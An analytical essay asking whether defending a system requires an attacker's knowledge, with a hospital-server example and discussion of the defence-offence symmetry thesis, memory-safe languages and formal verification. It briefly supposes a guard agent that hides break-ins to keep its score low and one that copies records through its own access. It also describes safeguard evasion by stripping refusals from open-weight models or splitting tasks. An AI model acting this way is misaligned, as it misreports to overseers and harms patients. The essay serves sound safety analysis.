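# Whether defending a system requires an attacker's understanding of it

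## What a defender can know about attacks, and why it matters for AI

Computer security protects computers and the information on them from people who would steal that information, alter it or block its owners from using it. Attackers and defenders study the same machines, and many security practitioners conclude that defending a system well requires knowing how someone would attack it.

For human professionals this mostly matters for training, but for AI it also matters for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, notes that AI companies have announced agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that look for and repair flaws in software (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If the practitioners are right, such an agent will know about weak points and be able to exploit them, so it will be dangerous if its aims ever depart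 from those of the people who run it.

Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "knowing how someone would attack it" means.

### The basic terms, on one server

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on a single server, which staff reach from the wards through a web page. The hospital bought the software from a supplier that also sells it to other hospitals.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, defines it more exactly as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Suppose the web page shows nurses any record they ask for, without checking whether the patient is in their care. The program does what its programmer wrote, but the page is vulnerable because it lets nurses break the hospital's rule, written or unwritten, about who may read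 which records. The definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also covers weak procedures and controls, so a hospital that leaves former employees' accounts open has a vulnerability even if its software is faultless.

An *exploit* is a working method, usually a piece of software, for using a vulnerability. Here it could be a short script that requests and saves one record after another. Some exploits serve only to prove that a flaw is real. Some attackers don't need an exploit, such as a thief who tricks a nurse into revealing her password and then logs in with it.

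A *patch* is a software change that removes a flaw. The supplier writes it, but each hospital has to install it, so CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, meaning one running copy. The supplier may repair the product in March while the hospital's copy stays vulnerable until June. A hospital that had switched off the faulty page was never exposed. The glossary of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2016) defines *zero-days* as flaws that the supplier does not yet know about.

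A *threat model* is a structured account of what the hospital is protecting, what could go wrong and what it will do about it. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* (2020) bases threat modelling on three questions: what are you building, what can go wrong, and what are you going to do? Adam Shostack, who takes credit for that structure, adds a fourth question, whether the team did a good enough job. The hospital's staff would draw the server, the ward computers and the internet connection, mark where the records are stored, and ask what someone could do to each flow of traffic.

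A *red team* is a group of people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission to test it. According to NIST's *red team* entry, the team is meant to demonstrate both the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders, called the blue team. The hospital might hire a firm to try to get into its records for two weeks while its own staff try to catch the intruders.

*Threat intelligence* is collected information about who attacks, what methods they use and what traces they leave. *Cyber threat intelligence*, a page from the engineers' association IEEE, distinguishes it from raw data. A list of hostile internet addresses is data, while intelligence would be an assessment that a certain criminal group is likely to target hospitals, together with the group's usual techniques and what they imply for a hospital's priorities.

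An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose the hospital has an AI agent guard the server and rates it by how few break-ins it reports. If the agent learned to keep the count low by hiding break-ins, it would be misaligned, even though no outsider had tampered with it.

### Four things "understanding the attacker" can mean

*System knowledge* is knowledge of how a system is built, what it must protect and what it should never do. At the hospital, it includes knowing that nurses read only their own patients' records, that no one on a ward needs a thousand records at once, and that the server has no reason to contact any outside machine except the backup service. None of these facts is about attackers, but a programmer who knew only them could write the missing check on the web page and close the flaw without thinking of it as a flaw.

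An *adversary model* states the powers that the defender assumes an attacker to have, and leaves open which attack will come. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, give a good example. Their adversary wants money, has technical sophistication and the best available AI agents, and runs short mainly of human labour. They do not assume the resources of a state, new ways of breaking encryption or privileged access to private infrastructure. The adversary looks for profit across a large population of victims and does not mind failing often. (They head this passage "Threat Model", a common usage; the two terms overlap in the literature.)

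The hospital could adopt the model as it stands and learn from it before anyone identifies a specific flaw in its systems. It cannot assume it is too small to be attacked, since another attempt takes the attacker almost no effort. It can continue to trust its encryption. The model doesn't cover a bribed records clerk, so the hospital would need another model for that threat.

*Weak-point knowledge* is knowledge of particular flaws in a particular system, such as a missing check, an update nobody has installed, or the open accounts of three people who left last year. A person can know about a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. According to CERT/CC, some vulnerability reports only warn of a general flaw in a named product, while others include example code that attacks it.

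*Attack skill* is the ability to find flaws and turn them into a working attack, or to imitate an adversary who does. Someone with attack skill would spot the missing check on the page, write a script to exploit it, run the script slowly enough to escape attention, and then look for a way from the server to the next machine. Weak-point knowledge becomes outdated once the flaw is patched, but attack skill remains useful against other hospitals and against banks.

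The dispute is about *attack knowledge*, which consists of weak-point knowledge and attack skill. Hardly anyone would want to withhold system knowledge or an adversary model from a defender.

In practice, these kinds of knowledge are harder to separate. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* has teams start with system knowledge, in the form of a diagram of their own system. Everyone in the room, technical or not, then suggests ways to attack it, prompted by a list of six general security concepts. This produces a list of possible weak points, which the guide warns teams to protect as sensitive information. So even a defensive exercise that asks for very little attack skill produces some weak-point knowledge.

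### The argument about AI

With these terms the worry about defensive AI fits into four lines.

1. Effective defence requires attack knowledge.
2. An AI that defends effectively will therefore hold attack knowledge.
3. A misaligned AI that holds attack knowledge is more dangerous than one that does not.
4. So defensive work does not, by its nature, call for weaker alignment.

The conclusion is that developers should not assume an AI that only protects things can do little harm, or be less careful about its aims for that reason. Getting from 3 to 4 also requires assuming that the more harm a system could do if its aims went wrong, the surer developers should be of those aims, which few people would dispute. The conclusion leaves open whether anyone should build defensive AI, and it does not imply that such AI needs more care than every other kind.

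There are three competing views of the premises. One is that a defender needs the attacker's full capability. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a strong form of this view. People who hold it accept premise 1 and usually the rest.

Advocates of sound design reject premise 1, arguing that builders who rule out whole classes of flaws have little need to know about particular ones.

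On the remaining view, somebody must have attack knowledge, but the "therefore" in premise 2 is unjustified because that somebody need not be the AI on guard. Zhuo and colleagues propose to confine attacking agents to audited practice networks and to distil what they find into separate agents that only defend. For the hospital, an attacking agent could work on a copy of the server in a sealed laboratory, and the agent on the live server could receive the results. If the results include a list of unrepaired flaws, the arrangement might keep attack skill from the guard but still give it weak-point knowledge, which is half of what premise 2 predicts.

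Premise 3, which is not part of these disputes, is less obvious than it looks when the defender is an AI already inside the system. As IEEE points out, a vulnerability causes harm only when someone is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. An agent guarding the hospital's server has that path from the first day. It also has *situational knowledge*, which is what a defender knows about one live system: its layout, unrepaired flaws, monitoring and planned responses. If the hospital has also given it broad permissions, a misaligned agent could copy every record under its own account without using an exploit.

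This weakens premise 3 for that one server, because attack knowledge adds little to what the job already provides. It would instead help the agent get into systems it was not given access to. But the same fact also supports the conclusion without relying on premise 1. Bengio and colleagues observe that an attacker who compromises an AI system used in an organisation's defences could leave the organisation open to other threats. The organisation would presumably be about as exposed if the agent's aims went wrong without an attacker's help. Someone who rejects premise 1 may therefore still have to accept line 4.

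### Required or useful, and for which job

"Requires" in premise 1 means that defence fails without attack knowledge. If that knowledge only improves defence, it is useful but not required.

The worked example in *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* shows what a team can learn from studying its own system and what it can learn from knowledge of attackers. A team at a grocery retailer is building a page where customers see their own details. While going through their diagram, the team members realise that someone who has not logged in could bypass the page and send a request directly to the server. They had missed this before the session, and it would have been a major flaw. A security specialist in the room then adds that the company's risk team has flagged lost revenue from online criminals who flood sites with traffic, and the team plans a defence against that too. The specialist's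 information was useful, but the team found the login flaw from its own diagram. The guide says explicitly that a team can begin without a specialist or knowledge of the wider threat. However, this is one illustration from an advocate of the method, and it does not measure what such teams overlook.

If defense requires attack knowledge, a hospital that wants an effective AI defender must accept and manage the danger in premise 3. If that knowledge is only useful, the hospital could choose a somewhat weaker defender that would do less damage if misaligned. The question is then how much weaker that defender would be.

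Premise 2 might still be true in practice even if attack knowledge is only useful, because suppliers competing for the hospital's business have strong reason to include whatever improves the product. An AI may also have attack knowledge that nobody chose to give it. Zhuo and colleagues argue that removing examples of exploits from a model's training data does not remove its ability to attack, because that ability comes from general skill in reasoning about systems and writing code. They base this on other researchers' results and did not test it themselves.

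"Defence" also covers several jobs, and premise 1 may hold for some but not others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted the arguments about AI's effect on attack and defence into five categories and separated hardening systems from the tactics of a live engagement. CERT/CC likewise distinguishes between designing secure systems, finding flaws, patching running copies and responding to incidents.

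Designing a secure system seems to depend mostly on knowledge of the system and an adversary model. For example, a programmer adds an access check because the records are private. But CERT/CC considers it unlikely that careful design and coding will ever keep all vulnerabilities out of released software, so someone has to look for the ones that remain.

Premise 1 is most plausible when applied to finding flaws. Bengio and colleagues note that the ability that lets an attacker discover vulnerabilities quickly also lets a defender find and patch them first, and they count automated discovery among the methods that underpin both defensive and offensive tools. Even here, the defender's understanding doesn't have to match the attacker's exactly. CERT/CC's account of discovery includes an alert user noticing that a feature looks out of place. A defender who has found the missing check can also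 report or repair it without writing the script that steals the records.

Installing patches takes hardly any attack knowledge. The hospital's technicians need to know which machines run the affected version and whether the update will break anything on the wards. They could better decide what to patch first if they knew which flaws criminals are currently using.

A monitoring program can detect attacks by comparing activity with the traces of known attacks, which requires threat intelligence, or with the system's normal activity, which requires knowledge of the system. For example, anyone who knows what nurses do would be suspicious if a nurse's account opened four thousand records at three in the morning. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI attackers to vary their methods and to work through a system's legitimate functions, as an authenticated user would. That would make comparison with known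 attacks less effective, and a patient enough attacker might also evade comparison with normal activity.

Once staff have caught an intruder, they need situational knowledge above all, such as whether the hospital can switch off the server while surgeons are operating. If they also know how such intruders usually secure a second way back in, they know where to look before they reconnect the server. Premise 1 could therefore apply quite differently to an agent that only installs patches and one that hunts for unknown flaws, even though a supplier would describe both as defensive.

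## The view that defenders need everything an attacker has

People who believe a defender needs all of an attacker's capabilities make few exceptions for particular jobs. Their argument starts from how good security professionals think.

### The security mindset

The best-known account is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's essay *The Security Mindset* (2008), first published in *Wired*. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote the address where the company should send them. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

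He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while good security professionals can't help thinking about how to make them fail, which means thinking like an attacker or a criminal. They don't have to exploit the flaws they find, but people who don't think this way will "never notice most security problems". He blames insecure voting machines, payment cards and medical devices on designers who lack this habit. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who cites the essay in *Thinking About Security*, a chapter of his book on the subject, also considers the ability to think like a bad guy central to the job.

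The hospital's web page has much the same flaw as the ant farm. It displays whatever record a nurse requests, just as the company posts ants to whatever address is on the card. The programmer may have known that nurses should read only their own patients' records. On Schneier's account, that knowledge does not help until someone wonders what would happen if a nurse typed in another patient's number.

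Schneier thinks defenders need the security mindset, the habit of noticing how a system could be made to fail, but this is only the first part of attack skill. He separates it from domain expertise, such as cryptography, safecracking or forgery, which he considers much easier to teach. Writing a working exploit would fall under domain expertise.

In the comments under the essay, though, a reader asked Schneier what he would say to people who exaggerate how similar the security and criminal mindsets are. He answered that he thinks the similarity is "pretty deep and essential", and that the difference lies in what a person does with that mindset. This answer is worrying when applied to AI, because it means that only a system's aims separate a defender from an attacker.

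Schneier supports this with anecdotes and does not compare defenders who have the mindset with those who lack it. Several readers objected that good engineers already plan for failure. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody chose, such as floods and lightning, while security professionals face an intelligent opponent who chooses the failure. Cahalan seems right, but a designer needs only an adversary model to remember that such an opponent exists.

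Colin Percival (2008), in *Security is Mathematics*, disagreed with Schneier about where the mindset comes from. He thinks universities have successfully taught it for centuries and that it is not particular to security professionals. If he is right, a defender could learn to question hidden assumptions by studying mathematical proofs, without studying attacks. Cahalan doubted this too, because mathematicians usually work in closed systems and real security systems are usually open. He recalled Schneier's story of hearing about an attack that bypassed a cipher's mathematics and protesting that it was cheating.

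### The symmetry thesis

Chris van Merwijk made a much stronger claim about AI in *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, which he posted on LessWrong on 20 June 2022. He had earlier co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a trained AI system might come to pursue goals its developers did not choose.

He holds that an aligned AI protecting humanity from misaligned AI needs "broadly speaking all the capabilities of the misaligned AI systems that it defends against". He attaches three conditions to this claim. The threat is existential, meaning that it could destroy humanity or its prospects. The defence has to last indefinitely. The defenders must also not damage humanity's potential themselves, which would presumably rule out abolishing computers as a defence.

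Van Merwijk allows that the defender may need a higher or lower level of each capability than the attacker has, and may need kinds of capability the attacker lacks. But he also says that a defender starting from the same resources as the attacker should be able to do all the damage the attacker could. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a defender with a lower level of some important capability probably couldn't do all the same damage.

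The thesis has two versions. In the weaker one, the hospital's guard must be able to find flaws, write exploits and evade monitoring, though perhaps less well than a criminal. In the stronger one, it must be able to do these things as well as the criminal.

Van Merwijk offers analogies for the thesis and three mechanisms that might make it true. None of the mechanisms is specific to existential threats, so the hospital server is a reasonable case to test them on.

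One argument for this view is that attackers and defenders need the same model of the world. Hackers and security professionals both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and how vulnerabilities arise in them. At the hospital, both the thief and the programmer who adds the missing check need to know how the web page requests a record from the server. Nearly all of this is knowledge of the system, and only the understanding of how vulnerabilities arise is attack skill. The overlap shows that a good defender has already learned most of what an attacker needs and could pick up the rest with little effort. That matters for AI safety, but it is a different claim from saying that defenders need everything an attacker has.

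One commenter on *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* objected that very few hackers or defenders understand computer systems comprehensively. Van Merwijk agreed, but said both groups understand them well enough for their work and have basically the same kind of knowledge. He may have conceded more than he intended, because attack and defense can require different knowledge. For example, a technician can install a patch while knowing almost nothing about the flaw that a thief would need to know about to exploit the page.

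**The same search for flaws.** Attackers look for vulnerabilities to exploit, and defenders look for them to repair. Of the three mechanisms, this one most clearly supports the need for attack knowledge. If nobody on the hospital's side looks for the missing check, a criminal may find it first. The defenders need to know the system's weak points and have enough attack skill to find them, though they can stop once they have found the flaw. They may even need to be better at searching than the attacker, because they have to find every flaw and the attacker needs only one.

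Van Merwijk thinks the search matters most when a single failure would be too damaging for defenders to wait for an attack and then fix the flaw behind it. An AI catastrophe clearly meets that condition. The hospital meets it partly, because its staff could restore a wiped server from a backup but could not undo the theft of records. They might also learn about the flaw from a theft at another hospital that uses the same software. They would then not have to search for it themselves, but the other hospital's patients would already have had their records stolen.

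An unequal conflict can include contests in which both sides need the same skills. An army occupying a country and the guerrillas resisting it fight very different wars, but when two squads meet, both need marksmanship, tactical skill and coordination. The closest parallel at the hospital is the hour after staff notice an intruder, when he is trying to keep control of accounts that they are trying to take back. It helps them to know what he is likely to try next. But they can also cancel accounts and unplug cables, which he can't do to them, and for that they mainly need situational knowledge and don't have to break into anything.

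Some defenders break into attackers' networks to disrupt their preparations. Andrew Lohn (2025) describes this in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a CSET paper, and observes that it makes defence look even more like offence. The squad analogy holds for this job, and the defender needs an attacker's full skill. But it is a job for governments, not for organisations such as hospitals.

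### Analogies and replies

Van Merwijk himself describes the thesis as "not well argued for" and suspects that it is too strong as stated. Critics can fairly object that his analogies prove little. He points out that former criminal hackers contribute to computer security once their motives change, and that security professionals could write malware if they wanted to. These examples show that people can use knowledge from one job in the other, but not that either job requires all of it, since people who are fascinated by computers may learn the skills for both.

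The three mechanisms don't depend on the analogies, but they don't establish the thesis either, as an exchange in the comments shows. A reader compared the thesis with the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the idea that humans can match whatever a misaligned AI does to gain power by doing something similar. Van Merwijk replied that a defender might be able to copy the attacker and also have much easier ways of staying safe. His thesis rules out those easier ways, because it holds that every adequate defence requires the same kind of skill as the attack. The mechanisms show only that some defences require attack skill, and he names a possible exception himself, software mathematically proven to be free of whole categories of flaws.

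In the security literature, Lohn in effect replies to the forum post, although he is answering a more general claim that offence and defence are similar. He accepts that both sides need to discover vulnerabilities, and that defenders often test systems by breaking into them, but he thinks it is easy to overstate the similarity. Rewriting code to remove vulnerabilities, restricting access to files and requiring a second proof of identity at login are purely defensive, while weakening a system's encryption and building infrastructure that investigators can't trace to its owner are purely offensive.

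A supporter of the thesis could answer that Lohn lists actions, not the skills behind them. Knowing which files an intruder would go for helps a defender restrict access to the right ones. That answer works less well for the attacker's side of the list. Van Merwijk thinks that defenders often need skills that attackers don't, and that the reverse is less common. Yet a criminal who robs hospitals needs to hide the attack's origin and collect the money, and the hospital's defenders need neither skill. "All the capabilities" therefore looks too strong for ordinary computer security, though "most" might be defensible.

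### The argument from attackers' costs

Zhuo and colleagues argue on economic grounds that a shortage of skilled people has protected most organisations for over a decade. Building a sophisticated exploit took expert labour, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools on everyone else.

Much of the labour went into studying the software, constructing the exploit and checking that it worked. These tasks cost about the same whether a program has fifty users or fifty million, so attackers preferred widely used programs. Zhuo and colleagues do not write the argument as a formula, but a simple one captures it. Suppose *n* organisations run the same software. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt on one of them succeeds, *v* the average takings from a success, *c* the cost of each attempt and *F* the one-off cost of developing the exploit. The attack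 pays when

*n*(*pv* − *c*) > *F*.

Suppose 40 hospitals use the record software, one attempt in twenty succeeds, each success brings in $20,000 and each attempt costs $200. The attacker can expect to make $800 per hospital, or $32,000 altogether, before development costs. If developing the exploit takes months of skilled work and costs $100,000, the attacker leaves the hospitals alone. If an AI agent can do it for $5,000, attacking all 40 makes sense, even though about 38 of the attempts will fail. This is why Zhuo and colleagues say that AI agents don't have to be expert hackers to be effective attackers.

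They expect *v* to rise too. Studying each victim individually has cost criminals too much, so they have relied on ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An agent that has broken in could read the victim's documents, work out what is most valuable and adapt its demands.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals would not trust such unreliable tools. They answer that early phishing kits, which help criminals trick people into giving away passwords, were also unreliable and still made money. Some experimental evidence goes against the broader idea that AI favours attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service running, they found no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success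 and the attackers' success at getting in. They conclude that the attacker's advantage is not inevitable. But a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the sides are equal, and a contest under shared constraints does not test the case that most worries Zhuo and colleagues, in which one attacker tries thousands of poorly defended targets.

Proponents also argue that AI developers can't prevent this by putting safeguards on their models. Developers filter what their models produce, control who may use them, and train them to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards do little against attackers who run their own copy of an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A little further training can remove the refusals, and the developer can't filter the output or cut off access. Even with a model that stays on the developer's servers, an attacker can break a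 task into steps that each look harmless.

This is a good reason to expect attackers to have capable AI, but it doesn't yet show what the hospital should do about it. Zhuo and colleagues say that they look at defences from the AI perspective and not at system-level defences, so their conclusion that existing safeguards fail is about safeguards on models. A well-built server might withstand an attack even if those safeguards work poorly.

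Proponents of this view also argue that defenders need attack skill because finding flaws does not show them how attacks will happen, which is the third claim. Suppose a scanner reports 300 flaws at the hospital and the technicians can repair ten a week. An agent that actually tried to break in might discover that an old account, a missed update and the unchecked page together give access to the patient records, and that most of the other flaws don't help an attacker. The technicians would then know which flaws to repair first. They could also begin with the flaws that criminals are already using elsewhere, but for software that only 40 hospitals run, there may be no record of earlier attacks.

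Attacking also gives a clear result, since an exploit either works or fails. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, so agents could learn on practice networks to find attacks that no human has written down. Lohn suggests that defenders would benefit, because few people can imitate an expert adversary and so few organisations can test their defences realistically. AI attackers could make such tests available to many more organisations.

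All this makes a strong case that attack skill is useful to defenders, but a weaker one that they need it. Zhuo and colleagues report no experiment that compares defenders who have an attacking agent with defenders who have only a scanner. They collect AI agents' best scores on security benchmarks as of early 2026, which vary widely even within one skill, from 12.9% on one test of flaw detection to 77.8% on another. They add that the benchmarks don't test whether an agent can chain several exploits into one attack, which the agent at the hospital would have to do.

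It also matters who should have the skill. Zhuo and colleagues, with their separate attacking and defending agents, want the defending side to have it, whereas van Merwijk's thesis is about the defending AI itself.

### Weak AI against strong AI

Van Merwijk wrote his post partly to answer people who dismiss the risks of AI by saying that we can just not build dangerous AI. He writes that "we cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI". If he is right, someone has to build AI that could cause an existential catastrophe, because nothing less could permanently protect humanity from misaligned AI without crippling humanity.

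If this view is correct, developers could not make a defensive AI safe by limiting what it can do, and would have to depend entirely on its having the right aims. An effective AI bought to defend one hospital could also empty the records of the other 39.

However, this conclusion depends on the stronger version of the thesis. If the defender can manage with a lower level of each capability, a weaker AI might hold off a stronger one if it has other advantages. Lohn lists nine advantages that people have claimed defenders have. For example, defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can add computing power to them. He notes that an AI agent running on a machine it has broken into may be short of memory and processing power, while the defenders can run a more capable model on better hardware. Nobody knows how much these advantages would help against an AI much more capable than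 the defender.

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a character says that if a system truly had no way of misbehaving, it would not matter that the enemy was cleverer than its designer, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". The character adds that such a system is very hard to build when an opponent is searching for strange states the designer failed to imagine, and that succeeding takes Schneier's security mindset. On this view, the designer doesn't have to be as intelligent as the attacker, but still has to think like an attacker.

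Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that a defensive AI would be at a disadvantage even against an equally capable hostile AI, because only the defender has to obey the law. They also argue that a hostile AI could defeat the whole defence by winning in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, whether computer networks, biology or physical infrastructure. A defender under those handicaps might have to be more capable than the systems it guards against, which would make a mistake about the defender's aims even more dangerous.

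## The view that sound design makes most attack knowledge unnecessary

Advocates of sound design accept that hunting for flaws one at a time puts defenders at a disadvantage, and conclude that defenders should do as little of it as possible. An attacker has to find only one flaw, while a defender has to ensure that there are none. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* compares these tasks to proving two mathematical statements, "∃ vulnerability" (there is a vulnerability) and "∀ secure" (everything is secure). It is possible to prove that every even square is divisible by four without checking each square, and a defender may likewise be able to secure a program without examining each possible flaw. Van Merwijk concedes that this possibility may limit his thesis.

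### Removing flaws without finding them

Suppose the hospital's record software contains 40 memory flaws (the numbers in this example are invented). A memory flaw is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. For example, the program reserves space for a 64-character surname but copies in whatever the web page sends. If someone sends 500 characters, the last 436 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker can choose those characters so that the server runs the attacker's instructions.

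The supplier's testers are good and find each flaw with a probability of 0.95. If their chances are independent from one flaw to the next, the probability that they find all 40 is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

On average they miss two. Now suppose an attacker is much less skilled and finds each flaw with a probability of only 0.5. The probability that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the testers missed is

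1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A second team of testers, equally good and fully independent of the first, would raise the chance of finding everything to about 90%. But flaws that the first team missed are probably hard for the second to find too, so the real gain would be smaller.

The supplier could instead write the software in a language that checks every memory access. When the 500 characters arrive, the program stops at the 64th. This prevents attackers from using any of the 40 mistakes to take over the server, even though nobody has found them. An attacker might still be able to crash the program. The language also doesn't fix the missing check on the web page, because showing a nurse the wrong patient's record involves no invalid memory access.

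The people who designed memory-safe languages knew that memory errors were dangerous, partly because attackers had exploited them for years. Designing the languages therefore took some knowledge of attacks, but only a few designers needed it, once and in outline, and the thousands of programmers who use the languages don't need it.

### Starting from the system instead of the attacker

Adam Shostack, who used to help Microsoft's product teams analyse their designs, has long opposed telling people to think like an attacker. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), a post on his blog Shostack + Friends, he argues that most people don't know what attackers care about or how they approach a problem. He compares the advice to telling someone to think like a professional chef, when most people have no idea how to cook a hundred dinners in an hour. He would rather have engineers start from the design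 of their own software, which they do know.

Shostack saw non-experts struggle when Microsoft asked every product team to do its own threat modelling instead of leaving it to a few experts. He reported in 2007 that some of the methods the company had taught ran to 11 steps. Experts could manage a step such as listing a component's assets, but everyone else got stuck on it. Teams also didn't know how many threats they should find or when they had done enough.

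Shostack went further in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016). He cited the US president's recent remark that tribal division in Libya was greater than his analysts had expected, and asked why a software developer would understand a foreign hacking unit any better when a multi-billion-dollar intelligence apparatus can misread a whole society. He still wants defenders to pay attention to what real attackers do, but he denies that defenders have to see the world as attackers do.

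Much of this argument is about what busy developers can learn, so it does not apply to an AI model that has already been trained on a great deal of writing about attacks. Shostack's claim that a team can defend a system effectively by starting from its design would still apply, but he supports it with experience rather than a comparison of teams.

John Kelsey, a former security consultant, gave a good reply in the comments under the 2008 post. He had often found major problems just by asking a system's designer "why can't I do X" two or three times. The designers usually had all the information they needed to find the attacks themselves, but they hadn't found them because they liked their systems and were looking for reasons attacks were impossible. In these cases, it took someone with Schneier's security mindset to make use of what the designer knew.

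In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005) criticises the security profession's habit of "enumerating badness", which means listing everything harmful in order to block it. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He thought it would be far easier to permit the 30 and refuse everything else. For a bank's website, he persuaded his client to divert any request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, instead of filtering out known attacks. He reports that the site held up well.

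This method requires a lot of knowledge about the system in place of knowledge about attacks. At the hospital, a nurse who asks for another patient's record sends a correctly formed request, so a filter like the bank's would let it through. To stop the request, the hospital would have to list which nurse may read which records and keep the list current as patients change wards. If the list is wrong, a nurse may be unable to see a record she needs.

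Ranum also objects to repeatedly attacking a system and fixing the flaws that turn up. If the method worked, he says, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs. He contrasts the browser with mail programs such as Postfix and qmail, which were designed as compartments with limited permissions and had very few flaws. He advises security professionals against learning to hack, because each exploit they learn becomes useless once everyone has patched the hole. He is right about individual exploits, but attack skill remains useful after the patch. He predicted that the enthusiasm for hacking would be dead within ten years, but more than twenty years later Zhuo and colleagues want to teach hacking to AI agents.

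Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes the alternative to hunting for attacks. His security expert distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from the deeper skill of making the argument that a system is safe rely on fewer assumptions. In her example, an ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading a file of passwords, so he hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so a thief might trick it into doing so. Seven hidden keys are hardly better than two, because someone who has found a way to read two hidden files can probably read the rest.

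The deeper solution is not to store the passwords. A *one-way hash* is a function *h* that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. For a password *p*, the computer stores only *h*(*p*). When someone types *x*, it computes *h*(*x*) and checks whether it equals *h*(*p*). A thief who copies the file learns *h*(*p*), which the computer will not accept as a password. The thief can still hash common passwords and look for matches, so designers mix a different random value into each password before hashing it, which forces the thief to attack each user's password separately. Designers can then argue that the system is safe without assuming that nobody can read the file.

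The expert also praises the developers of the operating system OpenBSD, who treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. They repair it without waiting for someone to show that an attacker could use it, so they don't need to know how to write the exploit. But she insists that defenders must also be able to reason about adversaries, and that inventing deep solutions takes a rarer talent than reusing other people's, which most programmers can do. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she concedes that someone building a very simple internet-connected system might get by with standard practice and well-checked software. She worries instead about systems so new that their builders have to invent the practice.

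### Memory-safe languages

Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, complains that AI policy discussions often count as defenders only those who watch for and respond to incidents. He would also include the engineers who design and write software. There is now good evidence that a general measure taken by these engineers can work on a very large scale.

Rust is a programming language that gives programmers about as much control over the machine as the older languages C and C++, but without most of their memory flaws. Every piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner no longer exists. Other parts of the program may borrow the data under strict rules. The compiler, which translates the code into a form the machine can run, rejects any program in which a borrower could use the data after its release or change it while another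 part is reading it. If a running program tries to read the 65th character of a 64-character name, it stops. Programmers have to learn Rust's rules about data, but they can follow them without knowing how attackers exploit memory flaws.

Google has been writing a growing share of new code for Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that memory flaws made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. A share can fall because other flaws become more common, so his comparison by quantity of code is more informative. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

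A rate based on one flaw is imprecise. If flaws turn up at random, finding one in five million lines is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which would still be roughly 900 times lower than the rate for the older languages. A more serious doubt is that Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. That could explain part of the difference, but hardly a factor of several hundred.

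The one flaw was in a component that reads images. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" when they need operations that the compiler can't check, and about 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. The flaw was a mistake in such code that let the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Google caught it before release and found that it was not exploitable, because Android surrounds some blocks of memory with forbidden zones that crash a program when it tries to access them. The people who design these zones think about how attackers use memory errors, but the zones work without anyone knowing where the errors are.

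Sound design seems to have saved time in Android, although it usually takes extra time, which would be a good reason for a supplier to avoid it. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review, and Google's developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often as comparable changes in C++.

Even so, more than four fifths of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory flaws. A programming language can rule out operations that are wrong in every program, but it can't by itself stop a nurse from opening the wrong record, because the rules about who may open which records depend on the hospital.

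### Proving a program correct

*Formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, can cover rules specific to one system. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that allocates the machine's memory and keeps other programs apart). Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009).

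They first specified in formal logic how the kernel should respond to every request. They wrote the kernel in C, then proved that the code can do only what the specification allows. Software called a proof assistant checked each step, so nobody has to trust that the mathematicians made no mistakes. Later proofs established that the specification enforces security rules, for example that no program can alter memory it has no authority over.

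The proof covers every possible request, including ones that no attacker has thought of. It therefore requires an adversary model, in which a hostile program may send the kernel any request, and very exact knowledge of the system, but not attack skill. Even so, work on the proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code beyond the 16 that earlier testing and use had found, though not all of them were security flaws.

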